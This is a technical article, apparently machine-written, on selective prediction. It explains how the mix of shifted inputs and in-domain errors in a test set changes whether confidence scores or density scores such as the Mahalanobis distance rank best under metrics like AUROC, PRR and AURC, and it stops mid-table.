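# How the mix of shifted inputs and in-domain errors in a test set decides which uncertainty score looks best

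## What is being compared when uncertainty scores are ranked?

In selective prediction, a machine-learning model answers some inputs and declines the rest. For example, a toxicity classifier can label most comments itself and leave the others to a human moderator, and a question-answering system can return nothing when its answer would probably be false. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the idea to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, where they gave its age as sixty years.

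To decide which inputs to decline, a system needs an uncertainty score, a number for each input that should be high where the model is likely to be wrong. Researchers compare the many proposed scores on test sets, and the results also depend on which kinds of mistakes a test set contains. The mistakes can be on inputs like the training data, on inputs unlike it, or a mixture, and a score that catches one kind may miss the other.

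In Geifman and El-Yaniv's notation, a selective classifier is a pair (f, g), where f is an ordinary classifier and g decides whether the user sees its prediction. The function g takes an input x and outputs 1 if the user should get the prediction f(x), or 0 if the user should get "don't know". In practice, g compares an uncertainty score U(x) with a threshold τ, and the model answers when U(x) ≤ τ. Coverage is the fraction of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, also lowers the risk. One of their image classifiers had an error rate of about 6.5% on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, but 0.9% when it answered only the 79% of images on which it was most confident.

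*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose the threshold τ. An operator can fix the highest tolerable risk and maximize coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimize risk. A moderation team that can review only 10% of comments has in effect fixed its coverage at 90%.

Only the order of the scores matters here. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) uses this point to distinguish selective prediction from calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A model that reports 99% confidence on every correct answer and 98% on every wrong one is badly calibrated, but it is a perfect selective predictor because a threshold between the two values removes every mistake.

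### Two sources of mistakes

*Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) attributes a text classifier's mistakes to ambiguous inputs near the boundary between classes and to inputs from regions with little training data.

Their results on ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset of mostly implicit hate speech, include a mistake on an ambiguous comment. The comment explains a group's success by saying that "they work harder than us". The classifier predicted toxic, but the correct label is neutral. The sentence is ordinary English and typical of the dataset, but it is hard to tell whether it expresses praise or resentment. A wrong prediction like this, on an input from the training distribution, is an in-domain error.

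*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) reports the other kind of mistake in its translation experiments. An ensemble of ten models trained to translate English into German received French sentences. The models tended to copy the French words into the output with high confidence. French is a shifted input for these models because it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Shifted inputs are also called out-of-domain or out-of-distribution, both abbreviated OOD.

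### Confidence scores, density scores and hybrids

Confidence scores use only the probabilities that the model outputs. For a classifier the simplest choice is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class, which papers also call softmax response or MaxProb. Turned into an uncertainty score, it is

U_MSP(x) = 1 − max_c p(c | x),

where c runs over the classes. Entropy takes account of the whole distribution:

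U_ent(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) · log p(c | x).

With two classes, MSP uncertainty and entropy always rank predictions in the same order, because both grow as the top probability falls toward one half. With three classes, the rankings can differ. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 give an MSP uncertainty of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.69 (in natural logarithms), while 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 give 0.45 and 1.00. The difference seldom matters much in practice. When Vazhentsev and colleagues compared entropy with MSP within their own method, they found a significant difference on one of eight datasets, and it was small.

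A model that writes text picks one token (a word or word fragment) after another, so it has no single top-class probability. Perplexity fills the gap. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the T tokens in the output:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ_t log p(token t | earlier tokens, x)).

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a perplexity of 1.41, compared with 1 if all three were certain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) treats perplexity as the counterpart of maximum softmax probability (MSP) and reports that it is a poor signal of shift. A summarization model trained on one news dataset, XSum, had lower perplexity on articles from another, CNN/DailyMail, than on XSum itself.

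Density scores ignore the output probabilities and look at the embedding h(x), the vector that an inner layer of the network (usually the one before the last) computes for the input. They measure how far this vector lies from the embeddings of the training data. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) brought to neural classifiers. The method computes the mean embedding μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

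U_MD(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

The inverse covariance gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training data varies more. A deviation of two units adds 4 to the squared distance in a direction with variance 1, but only 1 in a direction with variance 4.

Text generation has no classes, so researchers often fit a single Gaussian with one mean μ:

U_MD(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ).

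*Rainproof* (2022) points out that fitting a single Gaussian can go badly wrong because the embeddings of a generation model may form several clusters. Suppose one-dimensional training embeddings form two equal clusters, at −5 and +5, each with variance 1. A single Gaussian then has mean 0 and variance 26. An input at 0, where there is almost no training data, gets a distance of 0, the lowest possible. An input at the centre of a cluster gets 25/26, or 0.96, so it looks further from the training data. With one mean per cluster, the distances are 25 and 0, which puts the two inputs in the correct order.

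Confidence and density scores can disagree even when both come from the same network. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) describes a link that helps explain why. If the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian with shared covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. If the classes are also equally common, p(c | x) is proportional to exp(−D_c / 2), where D_c is the squared distance to the mean of class c. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between the squared distances. An input with squared distances of 1 and 1 to two class means has a Mahalanobis score of 1 and probabilities of one half each, so it is close to the training data but ambiguous. An input with squared distances of 100 and 120 has a Mahalanobis score of 100 and a top probability of 0.99995, so the classifier is almost certain even though the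 input is far from the training data. Real embeddings are only roughly Gaussian, but the example shows how an input can move far from all the training data without any loss of confidence.

A hybrid score combines a confidence score and a density score into one number. Because the two scores are on different scales, HUQ, the method of Vazhentsev and colleagues, first replaces each value with its rank in a reference dataset. It then uses the confidence rank alone for inputs close to the training data and a weighted average of both ranks for the others, with a weight that the developer tunes on held-out data. For the ToxiGen comment above, MSP uncertainty was higher than on 85% of the test inputs, the Mahalanobis distance was higher than on only 42%, and the hybrid score was higher than on 69%. The high MSP uncertainty was warranted, but the density score pulled the hybrid down. *To Predict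 or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) sorts the methods in its multilingual comparison into the same three families.

### Why the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" fit only loosely

Much of the literature describes these families in terms of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity and noise in the data, and more training data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty, also called knowledge uncertainty, comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. Vazhentsev and colleagues class MSP and entropy as aleatoric measures and the Mahalanobis distance as an epistemic one. There is some experimental evidence that different kinds of measure suit different tasks. In *Regression Prior Networks* (2020), which tested ensembles and related models on regression tasks, measures of total uncertainty were useful for detecting errors.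 Measures of knowledge uncertainty were significantly worse at that but far better at detecting shifted inputs.

The mapping is inexact, though, because each kind of score can also capture some of what the other is meant to measure. Entropy began as a measure of total uncertainty, and Vazhentsev and colleagues grant that it would be one if the model had access to the full Bayesian posterior, which it never has. Confidence also tends to fall on unfamiliar inputs, but not reliably. In the speech-recognition experiments in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, total uncertainty was best at detecting shifted audio. In the translation experiments, total uncertainty was misleadingly low when the models copied French, and measures of disagreement within the ensemble worked much better. Among density scores, a variant of the Mahalanobis method with a separate covariance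 for each class was hard to beat at selective classification on several ambiguous datasets. Vazhentsev and colleagues think this is because it also captures the decision boundary. "Confidence" and "density" are safer names because they describe how a score is computed without implying which kind of uncertainty it measures.

### Measuring a ranking: ten inputs by hand

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018), the curve for an image classifier on CIFAR-100 shows a risk of about 0.29 when the model answers everything and about 0.06 when it answers only the more confident half. For a small example, suppose ten inputs are ordered from least to most uncertain, and the model is wrong on the fourth, eighth and tenth. The threshold starts strict and loosens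 to admit one more input at each step.

| Inputs answered | Coverage | Newest answer | Errors so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | wrong | 1 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.5 | right | 1 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.6 | right | 1 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.7 | right | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.8 | wrong | 2 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.9 | right | 2 | 0.222 |
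| 10 | 1.0 | wrong | 3 | 0.300 |

The area under this curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, 1.532 / 10 = 0.153. Lower is better. A perfect score would rank the three errors last, so the risk would be zero for the first seven answers and then 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, giving an AURC of 0.065. Geifman and colleagues subtract this unavoidable part and call the remainder, here 0.088, the excess AURC. A random order has an expected risk of 0.3 at every coverage, so its expected AURC is also 0.3. Errors ranked earlier add more to the area. The one in fourth place accounts for 72% of it, because it counts toward the risk at every step from the fourth onward, starting when only four answers are included.

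Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, call AURC the foremost metric for selective classifiers, but values from different papers are not always directly comparable. Vazhentsev and colleagues report areas in the hundreds because they sum the risks where others average them. Software also affects the values. According to *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), one widely used implementation breaks ties between equal scores arbitrarily, and another lets the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage the score can reach, which favours methods that give many inputs the same top confidence.

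The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) uses a different curve. In the version from *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, inputs are rejected from most to least uncertain, and an oracle such as a human expert supplies the right answer for each rejected input. The curve shows the error rate over all ten inputs after each rejection. Random rejection lowers the error rate along a straight line from 0.3 to 0, while a perfect ranking reaches 0 after three rejections. PRR is the area between the random line and the score's curve, divided by the area between the random line and the perfect curve. Here the areas are 0.055 and 0.105, so PRR is 0.52. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means that correct predictions tend to get higher uncertainty than wrong ones.

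Newer work sometimes computes PRR from a different curve. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a study of programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, drops the rejected outputs and tracks the mean quality of those that remain. This definition gives a PRR of (0.300 − 0.153) / (0.300 − 0.065), or 0.62, for the ten levels in the table when quality is the share of right answers. The earlier definition gives 0.52 for the same ranking of the same ten inputs.

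Error-detection AUROC can be computed without a curve, as the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. In the example, three errors and seven correct predictions make 21 pairs. With predictions ranked from least to most uncertain, the error in fourth place scores higher than three correct predictions, the one in eighth place higher than six, and the one in tenth place higher than all seven. The AUROC is therefore 16/21, or 0.76. When each prediction is simply right or wrong, the oracle version of PRR always equals 2 × AUROC − 1, which here is 2 × 16/21 − 1 = 0.52. AURC has no such fixed relation to AUROC. Whether the metrics react alike to a change in the mixture of inputs is a separate question.

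### Detecting shift, detecting errors, rejecting both

The same scores are used for three tasks, and a good result on one can be a bad result on another. Every test input falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is in-domain or shifted and whether the model gets it right.

| Test input | Detecting shifted inputs | Detecting errors | Rejecting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| in-domain, right | keep | keep | keep |
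| in-domain, wrong | keep | reject | reject |
| shifted, right | reject | keep | reject |
| shifted, wrong | reject | reject | reject |

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, show that a score can be better at detecting shifted inputs but worse at deciding which predictions to reject. They compared MSP with Energy, a score computed from the network's outputs before the softmax step, on an image classifier that also received photographs of species it had not learned. Energy was better at detecting the shifted images because it scored the classifier's in-domain mistakes more like its correct predictions. It separated the shifted images from the correct predictions no better than MSP did. Energy was therefore the worse choice for a system that should reject both mistakes and shifted images. MSP confuses in-domain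 mistakes with shifted inputs, but this does little harm here because both should be rejected. Xia and Bouganis similarly argue that a system that will reject inputs with either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty doesn't need to tell the two apart.

How much the tasks differ also depends on what "shifted" means. For Xia and Bouganis, a shifted input belongs to a class outside the model's label set, such as a photograph of a car given to a pet classifier. The model cannot classify such an input correctly, so the row "shifted, right" is empty, and detecting errors over the whole test set is the same task as rejecting both shifted inputs and in-domain errors.

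Kamath and colleagues mean a milder shift, to a new domain where errors are more likely but many answers are still correct. They trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on questions from other sources, including news articles and trivia. They argue that declining every shifted question would be too conservative, because the model can answer some of them. Khallaf and Sharoff's results give an idea of how many inputs a model can still get right after a shift. Their classifier of simple and complex sentences had a macro F1 (an accuracy measure that weights the classes equally) of 0.83 on its own dataset and 0.68 on encyclopedia text, some of it in languages absent from the training data. Under this meaning of shift, every correct answer that a pure shift detector rejects counts against it.

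Kamath and colleagues also distinguish both meanings from questions that no reader could answer from the given passage. Those questions are themselves defective, whereas selective prediction concerns what this particular model would get wrong.

Both groups test on a mixture of the two sources. With π for the shift share, the fraction of test inputs that are shifted, the test distribution is

p_test = (1 − π) · p_in + π · p_out.

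Both papers write α for the in-domain fraction, so π = 1 − α. Kamath and colleagues set π to one half for their main results. Xia and Bouganis note that practitioners cannot control π in deployment and are likely to know very little about it.

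## Why does the make-up of the test set change which score wins?

The mechanism is easiest to see in error-detection AUROC. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) describes AUROC as invariant to the base rates of the outcomes, which is true as long as errors become more common without changing in kind. For example, duplicating every error in a test set leaves AUROC unchanged. Adding shifted inputs can change it, because they bring in new kinds of errors and often new kinds of correct predictions.

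Suppose the model, the scores, and the separate distributions of in-domain and shifted inputs all stay fixed, and only the share of shifted inputs, π, changes.

### The share of errors on shifted inputs

Take a test set of 1,000 inputs, half of them shifted, and a model that is wrong on 20% of in-domain inputs and 90% of shifted ones. It makes 100 errors in domain and 450 on shifted inputs, so 82% of the errors are on shifted inputs even though only 50% of the inputs are. This fraction is the error share:

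ω = π·e_out / (π·e_out + (1 − π)·e_in).

The relation is simpler in odds:

ω / (1 − ω) = (e_out / e_in) · π / (1 − π).

To get the odds that an error falls on a shifted input, multiply the odds that an input is shifted by the ratio of the error rate on shifted inputs to the error rate on in-domain inputs. Here that ratio is 4.5, so half of the errors fall on shifted inputs when only 18% of the test set is shifted.

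The mix of errors in a test set depends on the model as well as the data. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* reports accuracies for two image classifiers on BREEDS, a dataset whose shifted images show unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes. A convolutional network was wrong on 7.3% of in-domain images and 36.4% of shifted ones. A vision transformer was wrong on 2.1% and 24.1%. In a test set with 10% shifted images, those rates would put 36% of the convolutional network's errors on shifted images, but 56% of the transformer's. The transformer makes fewer errors on both kinds of image, but the reduction is proportionally larger in domain, so shifted images account for more of its remaining errors. Two research groups that use the same test set but different models could therefore test their scores on quite different mixtures of errors.

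### If every shifted input counts as an error

The simplest case is the one that Xia and Bouganis study, where the model cannot get a shifted input right and all the correct predictions are in-domain. A randomly chosen error is in-domain with probability 1 − ω and shifted with probability ω, so

AUROC = (1 − ω)·A_in + ω·A_out.

A_in is the probability that an in-domain error gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct prediction, and A_out is the same probability for a shifted input. Xia and Bouganis mention that AUROC at a given mixture is a weighted average of A_in and A_out. The weights are each group's share of the errors, with every shifted input counted as an error, so an equal mixture of in-domain and shifted images doesn't give equal weights. One of their classifiers, a ResNet-50, had an in-domain error rate of 19%, which gives A_out a weight of 0.84 in an equal mixture.

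Now compare a confidence score, with separations C_in and C_out, and a density score, with D_in and D_out. Setting the two averages equal and solving for ω gives the crossover point in terms of errors:

ω* = (C_in − D_in) / [(C_in − D_in) + (D_out − C_out)].

The numerator is the lead of the confidence score on in-domain errors, and the other part of the denominator is the lead of the density score on shifted inputs. Because e_out = 1 here, the shift share at the crossover follows from

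π* / (1 − π*) = e_in · (C_in − D_in) / (D_out − C_out).

The two scores can tie at a mixture strictly between 0 and 1 only if each is better at one of the two jobs. If the confidence score is better at both, it wins at every mixture. The scores can cross at most once, because the difference between their averages is linear in ω, and ω always increases with π.

Xia and Bouganis published ResNet-50 measurements for both situations. They compared MSP with ViM, which is the Energy score plus a measure of how far an embedding lies outside the main directions of the training data. ViM is therefore closer to a hybrid than to a pure density score, but it has the typical strengths and weaknesses of a shift detector. On in-domain errors, MSP reached an AUROC of 0.904 and ViM 0.806. Putting these values, the results on shifted images and the 19% error rate into the two formulas gives the crossovers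 below.

| Shifted images | MSP | ViM | Crossover ω* | Crossover π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.893 | 0.998 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Textures | 0.929 | 0.985 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Average of nine datasets | 0.910 | 0.923 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| iNaturalist (species photographs) | 0.942 | 0.901 | none | none |
| Near-ImageNet-200 (similar classes) | 0.856 | 0.789 | none | none |

When the shifted images are random noise, ViM overtakes MSP once they make up 15% of the test set, but it never does when they come from classes that resemble the training classes. MSP was better at detecting the shifted images on five of the nine datasets, so ViM would not beat MSP on those five with any mixture.

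The crossover for the nine-dataset average is fragile because it depends on a lead of 1.3 percentage points. If that lead were one point smaller, the crossover would move from a shift share of 58% to 85%. A large deficit on in-domain errors also raises the share of shifted inputs a score needs to win. The embedding part of ViM, which Xia and Bouganis also tested alone under the name Residual, detected noise better than MSP (0.913 against 0.893). But it scored 0.476 on in-domain errors, slightly worse than guessing, so its crossover against MSP on noise is at 80% shifted inputs.

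Penalizing the two kinds of error unequally has the same effect as changing the mixture. Xia and Bouganis give an accepted in-domain mistake a penalty of β and an accepted shifted input a penalty of 1 − β. Weighting each error in the average by its penalty multiplies the odds of ω by (1 − β)/β. If an operator penalizes an accepted shifted image three times as heavily as an accepted in-domain mistake, the crossover for the nine datasets drops from 58% to 32%. Two operators with identical traffic could therefore reasonably choose different scores.

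### If the model gets some shifted inputs right

Under the milder kind of shift that Kamath and colleagues study, correct predictions also come from two sources. Let κ be the share of correct predictions that are on shifted inputs:

κ = π·(1 − e_out) / [π·(1 − e_out) + (1 − π)·(1 − e_in)].

A random pair of one error and one correct prediction can now arise in four ways. Write A_si for the probability that a **s**hifted error gets a higher uncertainty score than an **i**n-domain correct prediction, with the error's source always first. Then

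AUROC = (1 − ω)(1 − κ)·A_ii + ω(1 − κ)·A_si + (1 − ω)κ·A_is + ωκ·A_ss.

If κ = 0, the last two terms vanish and the formula reduces to the simple case, with A_in = A_ii and A_out = A_si.

This decomposition comes from fairness research, where Kallus and Zhou proved it for a risk score applied to two groups of people. In their example, they trained a score on the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, with higher values meant for people who would not reoffend. Within each group the score ranked people about equally well, with an AUC of 0.74 for Black defendants and 0.70 for white defendants. But it ranked white defendants who did not reoffend above Black defendants who did in 81% of pairs, and Black defendants who did not reoffend above white defendants who did in only 60%. A score can rank people well within each of two groups and still rank the two together poorly, because one group's scores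 may be higher overall.

A density score creates this kind of offset by design. It gives shifted inputs higher uncertainty because they lie far from the training data. This helps it rank shifted errors above correct in-domain predictions, but it also puts correct shifted predictions above in-domain errors. Suppose a toxicity classifier trained on social-media posts misreads an ambiguous post and correctly labels an obvious insult in a legal transcript. The transcript's embedding lies farther from the training data than the post's, so a moderator following the density score would check the transcript first. The better a score separates shifted from in-domain inputs, the more consistently it misorders such pairs, so an A_si close to 1 tends to come with an A_is close to 0.

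There is evidence that real detectors react to changes in appearance even when the classes stay the same. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found this in every detector it examined on corrupted photographs and artistic renderings of familiar objects. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) similarly concludes that leading methods depend too heavily on such changes and so can flag inputs from known classes that a good model should handle.

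Confidence scores have no built-in offset of this sort, but they fail in other ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) attributes these failures to what the scores measure, which is whether the model is unsure which known label to assign. They miss shifted inputs that the model confidently misclassifies, and they flag ambiguous in-domain inputs even if the prediction is right. Both failures lower A_si. According to the same paper, embeddings of in-domain and shifted inputs can overlap, which would lower A_si for a density score too.

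### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers for a density score that detects shift well and a confidence score that is fairly good everywhere. The error rates are again 20% in domain and 90% on shifted inputs.

The weights in the formula are shares of pairs, and *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) writes them as counts. In a test set of 500 in-domain and 500 shifted inputs, the model gets 400 in-domain inputs right and 100 wrong, and 50 shifted inputs right and 450 wrong. Pairing each error with each correct prediction gives 550 × 450 = 247,500 pairs.

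| Error | Correct prediction | Pairs | Share of pairs | Confidence | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in-domain | in-domain | 40,000 | 16% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| shifted | in-domain | 180,000 | 73% | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| in-domain | shifted | 5,000 | 2% | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| shifted | shifted | 22,500 | 9% | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The confidence score orders 207,375 of these pairs correctly and the density score 207,000, so the AUROCs are 0.838 and 0.836. The density score is slightly lower overall even though it leads by 0.10 on almost three quarters of the pairs.

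The simple formula predicts a different result. It puts the crossover at ω* = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, which these error rates reach when 40% of the test set is shifted. At π = 0.5, it predicts that the density score wins, 0.88 to 0.85. The 50 shifted inputs that the model gets right cancel that lead, even though they are only 5% of the test set.

Repeating the calculation for other mixtures gives the following results.

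| Shift share π | Error share ω | Shifted share of correct predictions κ | Confidence | Density | Density minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.848 | 0.678 | −0.171 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.838 | 0.836 | −0.002 |
| 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.826 | 0.834 | +0.008 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.779 | 0.698 | −0.081 |

When few inputs are shifted, most pairs are entirely in-domain, and on those pairs the density score is barely better than guessing. As π grows, pairs of a shifted error and an in-domain correct prediction come to dominate, and the density score catches up. But at π = 0.95, about 70% of the pairs consist of two shifted inputs, in which case knowing that an input is shifted doesn't help to tell the error from the correct prediction.

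If the model is wrong on 55% of shifted inputs instead of 90%, and everything else stays the same, including π = 0.5, shifted inputs still account for most of the errors (73%). But they now also account for 36% of the correct predictions. Confidence scores 0.81 and density 0.71, even though density is much better at separating errors on shifted inputs from correct in-domain predictions.

### Why the density score can lead only in the middle

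Write G for density's value minus confidence's in each of the four comparisons, so that in the example G_ii = −0.30, G_si = +0.10, G_is = −0.60 and G_ss = −0.15. Let t = π/(1 − π). Multiplying out the four-term formula shows that the density score leads exactly when

e_in(1 − e_in)·G_ii + [e_out(1 − e_in)·G_si + e_in(1 − e_out)·G_is]·t + e_out(1 − e_out)·G_ss·t² > 0.

This is a quadratic in t. At small t the constant term dominates, and it is negative because confidence is better at sorting in-domain inputs. At large t the squared term dominates, and it is also negative if confidence is better at sorting shifted inputs among themselves. In that case, the density score can lead only between two crossover points, if at all. In the example, these points are π = 0.51 and π = 0.77, and the density score's lead never exceeds 0.01.

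The lower end of the range depends heavily on how well the density score does in domain. Raising its in-domain value from 0.55 to 0.70 widens the range to 0.31–0.80, moving the lower end by 20 points and the upper end by only 3.

A perfect shift detector makes the reason for the middle range plainer. Suppose a score always ranks shifted inputs as more uncertain than in-domain ones but orders inputs from the same source at random. Then A_si = 1, A_is = 0 and A_ii = A_ss = 0.5, and the formula collapses to

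AUROC = (1 + ω − κ) / 2.

A perfect shift detector's AUROC depends only on how much more common shifted inputs are among the errors than among the correct predictions. ω and κ are both near 0 when the test set has almost no shifted inputs, and both near 1 when almost all inputs are shifted (as long as the model gets some of them right). The AUROC therefore falls to 0.5 at either extreme, with a single peak in between. If the error rate is 0.2 on in-domain inputs and 0.9 on shifted ones, the peak is 0.86, reached when 57% of inputs are shifted. If the error rate on shifted inputs is 0.55 instead, the peak is 0.69. The confidence score's AUROC in the example is an average of four values that are all at least 0.70, so in this second case it beats even a perfect shift detector under every mixture.

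If the separations in the table stay the same, the two crossover points in the example exist only when the model is wrong on at least 88% of shifted inputs. Below that rate, the density score doesn't win on any mixture. The exact threshold is only illustrative, because the numbers are invented and in practice the separations would change along with the error rate. The threshold would be lower for a density score with a larger lead on shifted errors or a smaller deficit elsewhere. But every shifted input that the model gets right counts against the density score in two of the four comparisons, so a score with only a modest lead on shifted errors is still likely to need the model to get most shifted inputs wrong.

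*A Call to Reflect* offers a partial check on whether the signs in the example are realistic. It measured three of the four comparisons for a vision transformer, using MSP and the Mahalanobis distance.

MSP separated in-domain errors from in-domain correct predictions better than the Mahalanobis distance did on all six datasets. But the Mahalanobis distance still scored between 0.68 and 0.90, so the 0.55 in the example understates how well it did with these image classifiers.

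When the test set contains only shifted data, every comparison is between two shifted inputs. MSP also won here, on all six shifts that left the labels valid. On BREEDS, it scored 0.78 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.63. The gap ranged from 5.5 percentage points on corrupted CIFAR-100 images to 24 on unfamiliar subclasses of CIFAR-100.

The tests with entirely new classes compare shifted errors with in-domain correct predictions, because the evaluation left out the in-domain mistakes. The Mahalanobis distance usually did better on these tests, but mostly by a few points, such as 0.97 against 0.94 on digits the model had not learned. On iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs, it did much worse, at 0.71 against 0.86.

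No result compares an in-domain error with a correct shifted prediction, because that would need a test set that mixes in-domain and shifted images and keeps the labels valid. However, the error rates support the same conclusion. On the six label-preserving shifts, the transformer misclassified 7% to 26% of the shifted images. With the BREEDS error rates, a perfect shift detector could reach an AUROC of at most 0.79, even under the most favourable mixture. MSP reached 0.94 on the in-domain images alone and 0.78 on the shifted images alone.

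Density's advantage therefore grows as the test set goes from in-domain to mixed, then shrinks as the share of shifted inputs rises further. The usual rule, that density wins when shifted inputs dominate, is too simple because it leaves out this decline. Researchers have tested the pattern more directly by deliberately varying the mixture.

### Where the upper limit disappears

The upper crossover requires G_ss to be negative. If a density score is better than confidence at separating correct from incorrect predictions on the shifted inputs, it stays ahead even when the whole test set is shifted. This could happen if an input's distance from the training data closely matches how hard it is to classify, for instance in a test set that runs from slightly blurred images to unrecognizable ones. It did not happen in any of the six label-preserving shifts above, although two of them used image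 corruptions at five levels of intensity.

The upper limit also disappears when no shifted prediction counts as correct, because κ is then zero at every mixture. Whether a shifted prediction counts as correct can depend on the evaluator's choice as much as on the model, and researchers disagree about that choice. *ImageNet-OOD* describes three conventions for covariate shift, which changes how inputs look but leaves their labels valid. The first treats every such input as something to detect. The second treats them all as in-distribution, on the grounds that generalizing is the main purpose of machine learning. The third, failure detection, keeps the shifted inputs that the model classifies correctly and rejects the others. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) is close to the third. It proposes a single framework that rejects inputs according to the errors they could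 cause, whether or not a shift is responsible.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) defends the strict convention for some shifts. It argues that when an input has lost too much usable information to justify a confident prediction, a system should discard the prediction as unreliable. Under this view, a correct answer may just be luck. If a classifier names the right disease from a scan in which the relevant area is hidden, the correct answer is not evidence that the classifier is reliable.

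In the worked example at π = 0.5, the two scores are practically tied if the 50 correct answers on shifted inputs count as successes. If the evaluator wants those 50 rejected as well, the density score rises to about 0.88 and wins, provided that they lie about as far from the training data as the other shifted inputs. The confidence score would be at 0.85 or slightly below, since it tends to rank correct shifted predictions as less uncertain than wrong ones. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) also uses this stricter convention and shows that the best rejection rule then generally needs information about both confidence and density.

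## Do the summary metrics respond to the mixture in the same way?

The crossover points calculated so far apply to AUROC. Papers on text often report PRR or AURC instead. Some versions of these metrics always rank two scores in the same order as AUROC, but others can reverse that order on the same test set.

### PRR and AUROC

For right-or-wrong predictions, the identity PRR = 2·AUROC − 1 from the ten-input example holds for the oracle version of PRR under any mixture. To see why, let e be the error rate over the whole test set. The system hands a fraction r of the inputs to the oracle, most uncertain first, and T(r) is the fraction of all errors among them. The error rate that remains, counted over all inputs, is e·(1 − T(r)). Random rejection leaves e·(1 − r), so the area between the two curves is

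e · (average of T(r) over all r − ½).

The average of T(r) is the probability that a random error ranks as more uncertain than a random input. That random input is itself an error with probability e, in which case the chance is one half. Otherwise it is a correct prediction, and the chance is the AUROC. The average is therefore e/2 + (1 − e)·AUROC, and the area becomes

e(1 − e) · (AUROC − ½).

A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and an area of e(1 − e)/2. Dividing the uncertainty score's area by that of the perfect ranking gives PRR = 2·AUROC − 1.

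This matches the definition of PRR in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019). The triangles under its random and perfect curves have areas e/2 and e²/2, which again differ by e(1 − e)/2.

Malinin and colleagues recommend PRR because it doesn't depend on how accurate the classifier is. They contrast it with the area under the precision-recall curve, which for a random score equals the error rate. On CIFAR-100, that area was 69.8% for a single network and 67.2% for an ensemble, but the single network also made more errors (30.4% against 26.3%), so its higher value may not mean it detects errors better. The factor e(1 − e) cancels in PRR, but PRR still depends on the mixture because AUROC does. In the worked example with error rates of 20% and 90%, the density score leads in PRR between shift shares of 0.51 and 0.77, as it does in AUROC, and every gap between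 the two scores is twice as large in PRR.

### An area that includes the error rate

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, want a metric that also rewards a model for making fewer mistakes. They replace selective risk with generalized risk, which divides the errors among the answered inputs by the number of all inputs, answered or not. The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is then

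AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC).

This metric is the probability that, of two inputs drawn at random, the model gets the first one wrong and is more confident about it than about the second. Lower values are better. If e is the error rate, a perfect ranking gets e²/2 and a random score gets e/2.

With an AUROC of 0.85, AUGRC is 0.0185 at an error rate of 10% and 0.116 at 40%. The area is about six times as large even though the ranking is equally good, so raw areas from different mixtures can't be compared, as the worked example also shows.

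| Shift share π | Error rate e | e²/2 | AUGRC, confidence | AUGRC, density | AUROC, density minus confidence |
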